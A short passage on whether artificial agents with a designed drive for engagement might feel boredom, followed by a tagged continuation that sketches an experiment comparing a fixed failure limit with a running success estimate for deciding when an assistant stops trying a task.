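An artificial agent might feel boredom even if it doesn't need to. If Elpidorou's strong functional view is right, a designer who gives a lifelong learner a desire for engagement and a signal that restores engagement may have made the agent bored, even unintentionally. This gives designers a reason to prefer simpler mechanisms where they work equally well.

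An experiment could test how simple the assistant's counterpart to boredom can be. Researchers could give one version a fixed limit of 20 failures per task and another a running estimate of success, with the same budget and mix of impossible, easy and slow tasks for both. The version with the fixed limit would waste attempts on the impossible tasks and might abandon a slow one just before succeeding. If the version with the estimate still completed no more tasks, the assistant would need only the limit.
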